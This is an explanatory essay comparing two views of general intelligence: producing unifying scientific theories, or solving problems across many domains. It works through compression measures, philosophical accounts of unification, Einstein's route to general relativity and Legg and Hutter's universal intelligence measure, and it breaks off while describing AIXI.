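# What General Intelligence Consists In: Unifying Theories or Solving Problems Across Domains

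## Two answers to the question

General intelligence is the ability that lets one mind succeed in many domains, including ones nobody designed it for. Human beings are the standard example because the same person can learn to cook, keep accounts, speak a second language and study chemistry. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines with a comparable ability, but they disagree about what it consists in.

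One answer, the synthesis view, is that general intelligence is the capacity to create explanations that unify separate bodies of knowledge, as Isaac Newton and Albert Einstein did in physics. The other, the breadth view, is that it is practical competence across many kinds of tasks, whether or not it leads to new theories.

Two imagined systems show where these answers differ. Suppose one laboratory builds a physics system that finds a theory joining gravity and quantum mechanics, which physicists have sought for most of a century. But when the system runs a small office for a month, it double-books the meeting room, pays one supplier twice and never notices that the printer lease has run out. A rival laboratory builds an office system that never proposes a new theory in ten years of use. It does every desk job competently, including running payroll, handling contracts and angry customers,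 and learning new accounting software from the manual.

Which of the two is generally intelligent? Someone who picks the physics system can argue that it produced knowledge no human had. Someone who picks the office system can reply that a machine that can do only one thing, however impressive, is what people mean by a specialised tool.

### What the two systems would be doing

A scientific theory is a set of general principles that explains a group of facts and implies further facts that someone can check. Unification means explaining two or more groups of facts, or two theories, by one smaller set of principles. Newton's theory of gravity is the textbook case. Before Newton, Galileo had a rule for how bodies fall on Earth and Johannes Kepler had three rules for how planets move, and neither set of rules implied the other. In 1687 Newton proposed that every body attracts every other with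 a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. The Moon offers a simple check. It is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the ground is, so the Earth's pull there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker. A falling stone near the ground speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. Divide by 3,600 and the result is about 0.0027. The Moon's distance and its orbit of 27.3 days give, by geometry alone, an acceleration towards the Earth of about 0.0027 metres per second every second. The stone and the Moon obey one law.

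Physics today has a similar gap. General relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum mechanics describes matter and light at the scale of atoms. Each works very well in its own domain, but physicists have no tested theory for places where both matter, such as the centre of a black hole. The imagined physics system closes that gap.

The existing system most similar to the office system is a large language model working as an agent. A large language model is a program with billions or more adjustable numbers that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. During training, a computer compares the program's predictions with real text, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous collection of writing. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its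 answers. According to *The future of everything is lies*, an essay on the technology for general readers, developers train a model once at great expense and then run it cheaply many times, and it generally does not keep learning from use. A chatbot can refer to something from an hour ago only because the surrounding software feeds the whole conversation back in at every turn.

An agent is a model with access to tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. It selects an action, receives the result and selects the next, until the task is finished. Running an office for a month is agent work, and it is harder than answering a month's worth of separate questions, partly because models lack lasting memory.

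### The synthesis view

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, follows the philosopher Karl Popper in his view of science. According to the summary that introduces his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he holds that theories are "bold conjectures" which evidence can test but cannot supply. This is the strongest reason for the synthesis view. If the data never contain the theory, somebody has to guess it, and no amount of skill at finding patterns in data will produce it.

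Deutsch applies the same thought to minds in general. In *Creative blocks*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he writes that what sets human brains apart differs in kind from every other function of a program, and that nobody can specify it in advance as programmers specify the rest. It follows, for him, that nobody can test for general intelligence as one tests a piece of software. He would ask for the history of the ideas instead: which problem the thinker saw, why it seemed worth the trouble, what guesses failed. (He also has an argument from universality, on which a mind that can explain anything explicable leaves no more general kind of mind to build.)

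In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presented Deutsch with a case very similar to the imagined physics system. In it, a future model, "GPT-8", solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Altman's case did not require the model to be good at office work. Deutsch accepted that such a model would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

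Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reaches a similar position from experience. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, then discovering during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not come up with anything that was not already in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks current models are the same kind of student. They fill in the gaps between things people already know, and without a change of direction they will amount to "a country of yes-men on servers".

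His complaint extends to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that developers use to measure progress and compare systems. Wolf points to *Humanity's Last Exam* and *FrontierMath*, two collections of very hard questions written by specialists, and observes that every question has a known, closed answer. Copernicus had no such question to answer when he proposed, against all the learning of his day, that the Earth might go round the Sun. Wolf would rather test whether a model can challenge its own training data, make a general proposal from tiny hints, or ask a question that opens a new line of research.

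Wolf's biographical evidence is weak. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the technical university in Zurich, but Einstein was sixteen, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and did well in mathematics and physics. Wolf's two main examples also show different kinds of novelty. Special relativity is a new theory, while Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed a new use for CRISPR, a known bacterial immune system, as a tool for editing genes. So "Einstein-level" covers more than unification, even by Wolf's high standard. He expects AI to produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones, but says in advance that he would not count it. In mathematics, he would count a connection between unrelated fields that opens a new area of research.

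Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, agrees with much of this. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview with his colleague James Manyika, he says that today's systems lack "true creativity" because they may solve a hard problem but cannot come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. He wants to know whether a machine could invent a board game as elegant as Go, beyond finding a new strategy for it as DeepMind's program AlphaGo did. He has also proposed a test, now called the Einstein test, in which a system must make one of Einstein's discoveries using only the knowledge available beforehand.

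However, Hassabis only partly agrees with this side. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding "And I mean all". He reasons that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure of having built it until a machine matches everything the brain can do. At an Indian Institute of Science event, which the institute transcribed as *Fireside Chat* (2026), he also said that true general intelligence should not be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. When Manyika asked whether the proof would be a battery of tests or a spark of invention, Hassabis wanted both. He would therefore reject the physics system because of its month in the office, and also the office system because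 it went ten years without an idea.

### The breadth view

The term AGI comes from the breadth view. According to *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it in his 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", which covered nearly everything the field had produced, such as programs that could only play chess or only help with diagnosis. An AGI would be able "to solve general problems in a non-domain-restricted way", as a human can. This definition requires breadth, which the chess programs lacked, and does not mention discovery.

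In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis illustrates the point with the 1997 match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Hassabis, then a student, was more impressed by Kasparov than by the machine, because Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car.

Transfer, which means using what was learned in one domain to do better in another, is an important part of range. For example, a bookkeeper who moves to a hospital can still use her habits of checking and reconciling. Transfer comes in degrees, and Bergmann and Downie warn that a model isn't an AGI just because it carries skills over to related tasks. But without any transfer, a system would need a separate specialized component for each domain it covered.

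The best argument for the breadth view is that hardly anyone has ever proposed a theory that unifies two fields. If that were the test of general intelligence, almost all humans would fail it, even though the idea of general intelligence comes from humans. A defender of the synthesis view can answer that ordinary people do create explanations on a small scale, whenever they work out why the car will not start or why a friend has stopped calling. This is a fair reply, but the office system presumably does the same when it works out why the accounts do not balance, so the difference between it and the physics system begins to look like one of degree.

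The best-known statement of the breadth view is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more practical than Goertzel's wording, since wages and job descriptions give some idea of what the work is. But Bergmann and Downie, drawing on a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, point out that it leaves out abilities whose economic value is hard to state, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also ask whether a system "outperforms" people at a job that law or custom never lets it do. The definition allows for discovering theories, since research is economically valuable work. However, a system could qualify without discovering any, because it only has to outperform humans at "most" work, and very few jobs consist of proposing theories. OpenAI now puts less weight on the term AGI,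 judging by the new principles it issued in 2026, which heise online compares with the charter in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

People who accept the breadth view disagree about how much breadth is enough and how well a system must perform. In an exchange described by Bergmann and Downie, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. The DeepMind paper is stricter and does not count a model as able to write code if its code is unreliable. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for a single system, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of working code. None of the five requires a new theory. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, denies that general intelligence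 exists in people or machines.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments between the two camps often fail to meet because they run together three questions:

1. What should the term "general intelligence", or AGI, mean?
2. Which underlying ability produces the achievements that people attribute to it?
3. What could a system with that ability accomplish?

People can disagree about whether AGI has been built because they define it differently. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it might have built AGI, according to *ChatGPT-6 Astra* (Beierlein, 2026). In October, Hassabis said that AGI was still two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Both statements could be true of the same machines if OpenAI was using something like its charter definition. That definition requires the ability to do most paid work, while Hassabis's requires every human cognitive ability.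 Definitions can be more or less useful, but no experiment can show which is correct. The choice matters most when someone has made a commitment that depends on the word, as OpenAI did when it made the benefits of AGI its mission.

The question about the underlying ability, by contrast, has a factual answer. Finding theories and doing office work might draw on one capacity, or on two that develop separately. Imagining systems that can do only one of these assumes that the capacities are separate, which may be wrong. Finding a theory of quantum gravity would presumably require planning over months, keeping track of failed attempts and spotting mistaken calculations, and a system with those skills should be able to manage a diary. The same achievement can also come from different abilities. Deep Blue won at chess largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which is not how Kasparov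 played. A machine might likewise arrive at a theory by testing millions of candidates against the data. This is why Deutsch asks for the story behind a discovery as well as the discovery, and why a list of successes alone cannot show which view of the ability is right.

Wolf's essay is mainly about what such systems could accomplish, and it does not mention AGI. He criticizes a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could pack a century of discoveries into five to ten years. In the interview with Manyika, Hassabis takes a position between them. He expects human experts to supply the conjectures for the next decade or so, while AI tools make those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. If he is right, competence without synthesis would still change science a great deal. Wolf believes that rare changes of paradigm account for most of a century's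 progress and that the rest is "mostly noise". If so, multiplying the rest by a hundred would achieve much less than it sounds. Hassabis and Wolf differ over how often scientific progress depends on a new idea and how often it depends on somebody doing the work, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle.

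## Theory: intelligence as finding one explanation for many facts

Newton's law of gravity seems to be a smaller set of principles than the rules of Kepler and Galileo, but checking this requires a way to measure size. Counting laws does not work, because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law without explaining anything new. The most exact proposal comes from computer science, where a theory's size is measured in bits (0s and 1s), like the size of a computer file.

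### Theories as short descriptions

Compression means describing data in fewer bits by stating the regularity behind them. A file that repeats "01" a million times takes two million bits to write out, but a one-line program can print it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently built a theory on this observation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose programming language, that prints x and stops. A long string with a simple pattern has a low K. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program can do much better than include the whole record.

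The choice of language has a limited effect on K(x). A program written in one language will run in another with an interpreter added, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the data. K(x) therefore differs between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for an enormous data set but can be decisive for a small one.

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program under a million bits can print that string. So a scientist can show that some data have a description of 2,000 bits by producing it, but cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists. Theorists still use K as an ideal, for example in AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent.

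A more practical version, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is the minimum description length rule. Given data D, choose the theory T that minimises

L(T) + L(D given T)

where L(T) is the length of the theory and L(D given T) is the length of whatever someone must add to recover the data exactly, such as the values of constants and the errors in the predictions. A very crude theory is short but leaves large errors to list. A theory that memorises every observation leaves no errors but is as long as the data. The best theory lies somewhere in between.

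The same idea gives a test for whether two bodies of data, x and y, share structure. Let K(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that prints both. Running the shortest program for x and then the shortest program for y also prints both, so K(x, y) is at most K(x) + K(y), give or take a few bits. The difference between K(x) + K(y) and K(x, y) measures how much structure x and y share, and it is close to zero if they are unrelated.

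Suppose x is a table of observed positions of the planets and the Moon, and y is a list of timings of falling stones. The bit counts in this example are invented.

| Part of the description | Kepler's rules, for the orbits | Galileo's rule, for the stones | Newton's theory, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 400 | 150 | 350 |
| Constants | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| Measurement errors | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
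| Total | 1,700 | 700 | 2,150 |

The two separate descriptions take 2,400 bits together and Newton's takes 2,150, a saving of 250. Replacing two sets of rules with one saves 200 bits. The other 50 are saved because Newton's description doesn't need to state the acceleration of a falling stone, which Galileo had to measure and state. In Newton's theory, it follows from the Moon's orbit by running the calculation with the factor of 3,600 backwards (assuming that everyone already knows the size of the Earth). The measurement errors take the same number of bits either way, because they have no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

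Although the combined description is only about a tenth shorter than the separate ones, the chance that two unrelated sets of data would share 250 bits of structure is roughly one in 2²⁵⁰, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. A more reasonable doubt is that someone might find much shorter separate descriptions of the orbits and the stones, which would shrink the gap.

### When a patch is cheaper

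A short description isn't always the true one, as two attempts to preserve Newton's theory show. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and explained the difference by the pull of an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated. In 1859 he reported a similar problem with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century on modern figures. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and the discrepancy is instead explained by general relativity.

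We can apply the minimum description length rule to Mercury, again with invented numbers. Newton's rules take 350 bits, and listing Mercury's deviations as unexplained errors takes another 100, for a total of 450. Adding Vulcan takes 60 bits to state its mass and orbit but removes the errors, which brings the total down to 410. General relativity also removes the errors, but it takes 1,250 bits because its rules have to describe curved space and time. The rule would therefore have favored Vulcan over general relativity by 840 bits.

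General relativity becomes the shorter theory as anomalies accumulate. If Newton's theory needs a separate 60-bit patch for each new anomaly, and general relativity covers them all with no additional bits, the two are equally long at fifteen anomalies and general relativity is shorter from the sixteenth on. Only one anomaly was known in 1859, so the rule of choosing the shorter theory favors patching Newton's. This gives the wrong answer about Mercury, although the same reasoning gives the right answer about Uranus, and astronomers could have told the two cases apart only by using a telescope.

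The figure of 1,250 bits also depends on the language. General relativity takes one line of symbols if the language already includes the geometry of curved spaces, but it takes a book if that geometry has to be built first. With so few anomalies to explain, the choice of language can decide which theory counts as shorter.

### Philosophers on unification

Philosophers approached the problem by asking what makes something an explanation. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws. The same approach should work for explaining a law by a broader law, but they raised a difficulty with this in a footnote. If Kepler's laws are combined with Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, Kepler's laws follow logically from the combination because they are part of it, but the combination doesn't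 explain why planets move as they do.

This objection rules out any account that says a theory unifies facts just by implying many of them. It doesn't rule out the compression account, because a program that states Kepler's laws and then Boyle's law is as long as the two separate programs combined, so joining them compresses nothing.

Friedman (1974) offered a different solution in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, arguing that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given. Salmon (1990) says he was apparently the first philosopher to state this idea clearly and try to work out the details. Friedman counted a conjunction as more than one phenomenon if a person could have good grounds for accepting one part without thereby having good grounds for accepting the whole. The conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's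 law therefore counts as two, because someone can have excellent evidence about planets and none about gases. Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's definition excludes explanations that draw on several independent laws, such as the explanation of thunder, which uses laws of electricity, heat and sound.

Kitcher himself, in papers of 1981 and 1989, proposed counting patterns of argument instead of laws. One pattern in Newtonian physics is to list the forces on a body, add them up, divide by its mass to get the acceleration, and work out the path. The same steps apply to a stone, the Moon and the tides. For Kitcher, the best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided that the patterns are strict. Strictness is necessary because "God willed it, and what God wills happens" is a single pattern that yields every fact. It is too loose to count,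 since it would have worked equally well if the facts had been different.

Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), supplies numbers. His approach is Bayesian, which means that it represents degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. The information that one fact p gives about another fact q is

I(p, q) = log₂ [ Pr(q given p) / Pr(q) ]

in bits. If learning p leaves the probability of q unchanged, the information is zero. If it doubles the probability, the information is one bit. A hypothesis h unifies p and q to the degree that it makes them more informative about each other than they were without it:

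U = I(p, q assuming h) − I(p, q)

One of his examples is Mars, which goes round the sky once in 1.88 years. Every 2.14 years it also appears to stop, move backwards for a while and then go on. In Ptolemy's ancient system, the Earth is at the centre and each planet rides on a small circle called an epicycle, which produces the backward motion. The speed of the epicycle is a separate quantity, so an astronomer cannot calculate the 2.14 years from the 1.88. In Copernicus's system, the Sun is at the centre and Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so either period can be calculated from the other. The Earth completes one lap a year and Mars completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, so the Earth gains 0.468 of a lap each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468, or 2.14, years.

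Suppose that before anyone measured the interval between backward motions, 64 values seemed equally likely. If Copernicus is right, the 1.88 years determines which value is correct and so supplies log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the interval, whereas on the bare Ptolemaic hypothesis it supplies none. Myrvold proves that the support two facts together give a hypothesis is the sum of the support each gives alone, plus U. So if each fact alone is neutral between the two systems, the two together favour Copernicus by a factor of 64.

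The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that the choice between the two systems was at first a matter of taste, since both used more than thirty circles and predicted about equally well. Myrvold's calculation reveals a difference that counting circles misses. However, Ptolemy did tie the epicycles to the motion of the Sun, and with that condition his system links the two numbers as well as Copernicus's does. Myrvold replies that the condition is an extra assumption, which an astronomer who had not yet seen the data would have had little reason to expect. In terms of compression, Ptolemy's theory needed extra bits to link the two numbers.

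The two measures are closely related. An efficient code uses −log₂ Pr bits for an event of probability Pr, so common events get short codes. If L is this code length, Myrvold's I(p, q) equals L(p) + L(q) − L(p, q), which has the same form as the gap between K(x) + K(y) and K(x, y).

In *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) distinguishes two ways a theory can unify facts. It can make them informative about each other, or it can explain what they have in common by a common origin. He argues that only the first kind of unification adds to the evidence for a hypothesis, and that the second is at best a limited guide to where to look. If he is right, the sense of illumination that a good theory gives is not itself evidence that the theory is true.

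### Deutsch's universal explainers

All of these measures compare theories that somebody has already thought of. Deutsch regards the thinking-of as the part that matters. Bayesian updating, he writes, can adjust guesses or choose among those that exist, but cannot produce a new one. He also holds that this creative ability has no degrees. He develops the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes at length, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs as follows:

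1. A human brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Only speed and memory limit it in practice, and people can extend both with technology, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
3. Thinking is a kind of computation. If another mind had some special organ for thinking, that organ would itself be a computer, and a person could add a device that did the same job.
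4. That leaves the possibility of ideas that people could never grasp even with unlimited hardware. Deutsch says that to believe in these is to believe that the world cannot be explained, which he compares to belief in the supernatural.
5. People can therefore create any explanation that any mind can create, and no more general kind of explainer is possible.

Deutsch concludes that a machine either has this ability or lacks it, and that AGI will arrive in one "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a list of points from one of his talks, states that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He is more cautious in the book, where he calls the idea that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer "my guess" and allows that there could be other levels of universality in between.

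The obvious objection is that people differ enormously in what they can explain. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel cites a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, brain damage aside, they lack software. He compares them to a friend who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, though nothing in his brain prevents him. When Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He sees an adult who cannot read a driving licence as being like someone from another culture, with far more than a language to learn.

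Patel then cites identical twins who grew up in separate families and whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which looks like an effect of genes. Deutsch answers that an unknown factor could be responsible, such as a trait in the child that leads parents to treat it differently without noticing. This reply is weak because an unknown factor could account for any result, and Deutsch elsewhere demands testable theories. He could have answered better with a point he makes in the same interview, that software can be genetic too and people can still change what they are born with. On that reading, the twin studies show that people start from different points, but not how far each could progress.

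The survey makes the conclusion look secure, but step 4 is weaker. Humans can explain quantum theory and chimpanzees cannot, so something can be beyond one kind of mind without being supernatural or beyond every mind. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond humans in the same way. Deutsch thinks humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, but that is the point in dispute, and it does not follow from humans being universal computers. A commenter on the forum post observes that, given unlimited time and paper, he could work through an enormous calculation by hand without understanding the answer. Another points out that if there were something no human could think of, no human could name it.

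Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what is possible with unlimited time and memory. It doesn't show how long a particular mind would need to reach a particular theory, which could be far longer than a physicist's career.

Deutsch's account of prehistory brings him closer to the breadth view than his argument suggests. Early humans learned to make clothes and campfires by copying one another. He argues that to copy someone cutting a groove in wood, a child has to guess what the groove is for, and that guess is an explanation. People therefore used the same ability that produces physics for ordinary learning during hundreds of thousands of years when almost nobody invented anything. A test that counted new theories would have failed to detect their general intelligence.

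### General relativity as a test case

In 2008, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that science comes from a drive to compress observations, meaning to find simpler descriptions of them. If he is right, discoveries should happen where there are observations to compress. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from January 2026, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues that general relativity is a counterexample.

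Zahavy uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If every bean in the bag is white and these beans came from the bag, they are certainly white. Induction infers the rule from many cases, as when someone draws handful after handful of white beans and concludes that the whole bag is white. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, as when someone finds white beans on the table, sees the bag nearby and guesses that they came from it. Sometimes no known rule explains the fact, and the reasoner has to invent one. Zahavy thinks that language models are already good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

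Einstein's path to the theory began in 1907, when the physicist Johannes Stark asked him for a review article on special relativity. Einstein's 1905 theory covers only observers who move at constant velocity, and he wanted to include acceleration. He had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor comes up to meet them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. Inside the box, acceleration and gravity look the same. Einstein adopted this as the equivalence principle, and by 1912 he had concluded from it that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

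He lacked the mathematics to turn the principle into a full theory. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, and together they came very close to the final equations. They then rejected them because of a mistaken belief that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The theory they published in 1913 had ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that it failed to account for Mercury's orbit and for rotation. In November he went back to his earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks. On 18 November he announced that his new equations gave the correct orbit for Mercury, and on 25 November he presented the final version:

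R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy present, and κ is a constant.

Zahavy stresses that the data gave little reason for any of this. In Newton's theory a body has one mass that resists being pushed and another that gravity acts on, and experiments had shown the two to be equal to within about one part in a billion. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers could explain it with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. The bending of starlight, which confirmed general relativity, was observed only years later. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and so no reason to rethink space and time.

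A defender of compression can answer that Einstein was compressing the laws of physics, and that those laws contained obvious redundancy. Newton's theory gave no reason for inertial and gravitational mass to be equal, so it had to add their equality as a separate fact, which the equivalence principle makes unnecessary. Newton's gravity also acted instantly across any distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields that take time to spread. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI might notice such a contradiction in the scientific literature, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he adds that finding a bug is different from fixing it.

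Special relativity supports the case for preferring theories with fewer assumptions. According to Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, the known experiments initially fitted Einstein's theory and Hendrik Lorentz's about equally well. Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light, and assumed that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein did without the ether, and his theory later yielded E = mc². A preference for fewer assumptions would have favoured Einstein's theory. But it would also have favoured J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge dotted with electrons, which was simple and matched what physicists knew but turned out to be wrong.

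Zahavy's first reply to the defender is that simplicity is often visible only afterwards, since Einstein abandoned equations and his work grew more complex before he reached the theory. This doesn't damage the minimum description length rule, which compares finished theories however they were reached. Zahavy's second reply is that a system aiming for compression might have added Vulcan to Newton's theory rather than adopt a new geometry. The invented bit counts for Mercury show how that can happen even when the finished theory is available. Stating that the two masses are equal takes very few bits, so removing the statement saves little. The compression account can still explain why physicists were right to accept general relativity once the evidence had accumulated, or once they treated curved geometry as a standard tool, but it has more trouble explaining why anyone would have started on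 the theory in 1907.

Zahavy's own history, however, weakens the claim that Einstein had no error signal, which was roughly true only at the beginning. By 1915, the failure to predict Mercury's orbit was one of the reasons Einstein gave up his earlier equations. A week before he presented the final ones, he announced that he had explained the orbit.

Zahavy concludes from this case that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap. He argues that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by simulating a bodily experience, and that a model with only text has no such experience to simulate. He suggests training AI in simulated worlds where it can intervene, for instance by cutting the lift's cable and observing what happens. *Position*, the abstract listed by a machine-learning conference, also uses the phrase "structurally incapable". But The Decoder's report on the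 paper, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, says he concedes that models can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. On that account, the only thing they cannot do is invent a new kind of explanation.

Zahavy argues for this claim but reports no experiment, such as an Einstein test in which a model is given the physics of 1907 and fails to find the principle. He reasons from a single discovery, relying partly on Einstein's memories of how he made it, and there may be other ways to reach it. Zahavy also says that the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark, which require working out a hidden rule from two to five examples, call for abductive reasoning. If so, a language model that solves them is doing some sort of abduction, and the remaining question is how far that ability extends. One clear counterexample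 would refute a claim as strong as "structurally incapable."

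## Theory: intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

A theory of intelligence can also start from what a mind achieves. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition expresses the breadth view, but the formula they built from it uses Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure that theorists apply to explanations, so the two views can be compared exactly.

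### The universal intelligence measure

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. It has to learn them from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

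Here π is the agent, a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Each μ is an environment, a rule that produces observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

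The environments have to be weighted unequally, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it gives 58. Legg and Hutter want the agent that guesses 10 to score higher on average, though they accept that a sensible guess can fail. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", but in the thirteenth round he shoots anyone who says it, so a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive.

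### Two agents in three games

This small calculation illustrates the measure with games of ten rounds each. The first two games are simplified versions of Legg and Hutter's, and the bit counts are invented.

- In the switching game there are two buttons, and the agent earns 0.1 whenever it presses a different button from the round before.
- In the slide game, resting at the bottom earns 0.01. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down, whatever it does, and earns 0.2.
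- In the chess game, each round is a game against a strong player, and a win earns 0.1.

One agent is a chess program that wins every game of chess and, in any other game, repeats the first action on its list. It earns nothing in the switching game. On the slide, it rests for all ten rounds and earns 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The other agent is a simple learner that loses every game of chess. It tries the first action twice, then the second twice, guesses the rule from the rewards, and follows it. In the switching game, it earns 0.1 while experimenting and 0.6 in the last six rounds. On the slide, it earns 0.22 while experimenting and then 0.6 from three more slides.

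| Game | K in bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Slide | 7 | 1/128 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Chess | 15 | 1/32,768 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0008 | 0.0283 |

The learner scores about 35 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue below a more general learner, though they don't calculate scores, and Hassabis would agree with that ranking.

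Oddly, the weights would also make one more correct switch worth about a hundred times as much to the learner as winning all ten games of chess. A real office and a universe with curved space and time each take far more bits to describe than chess, so either alone would count for almost nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is strong if the measure is meant to reflect how much a task matters to anyone, but Legg and Hutter meant it to reflect how well an agent copes when it knows nothing in advance.

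### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. In each round it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drops those that contradict what has happened so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every bit of length.
3. For every possible plan, it averages the future rewards that these programs predict, using the weights.
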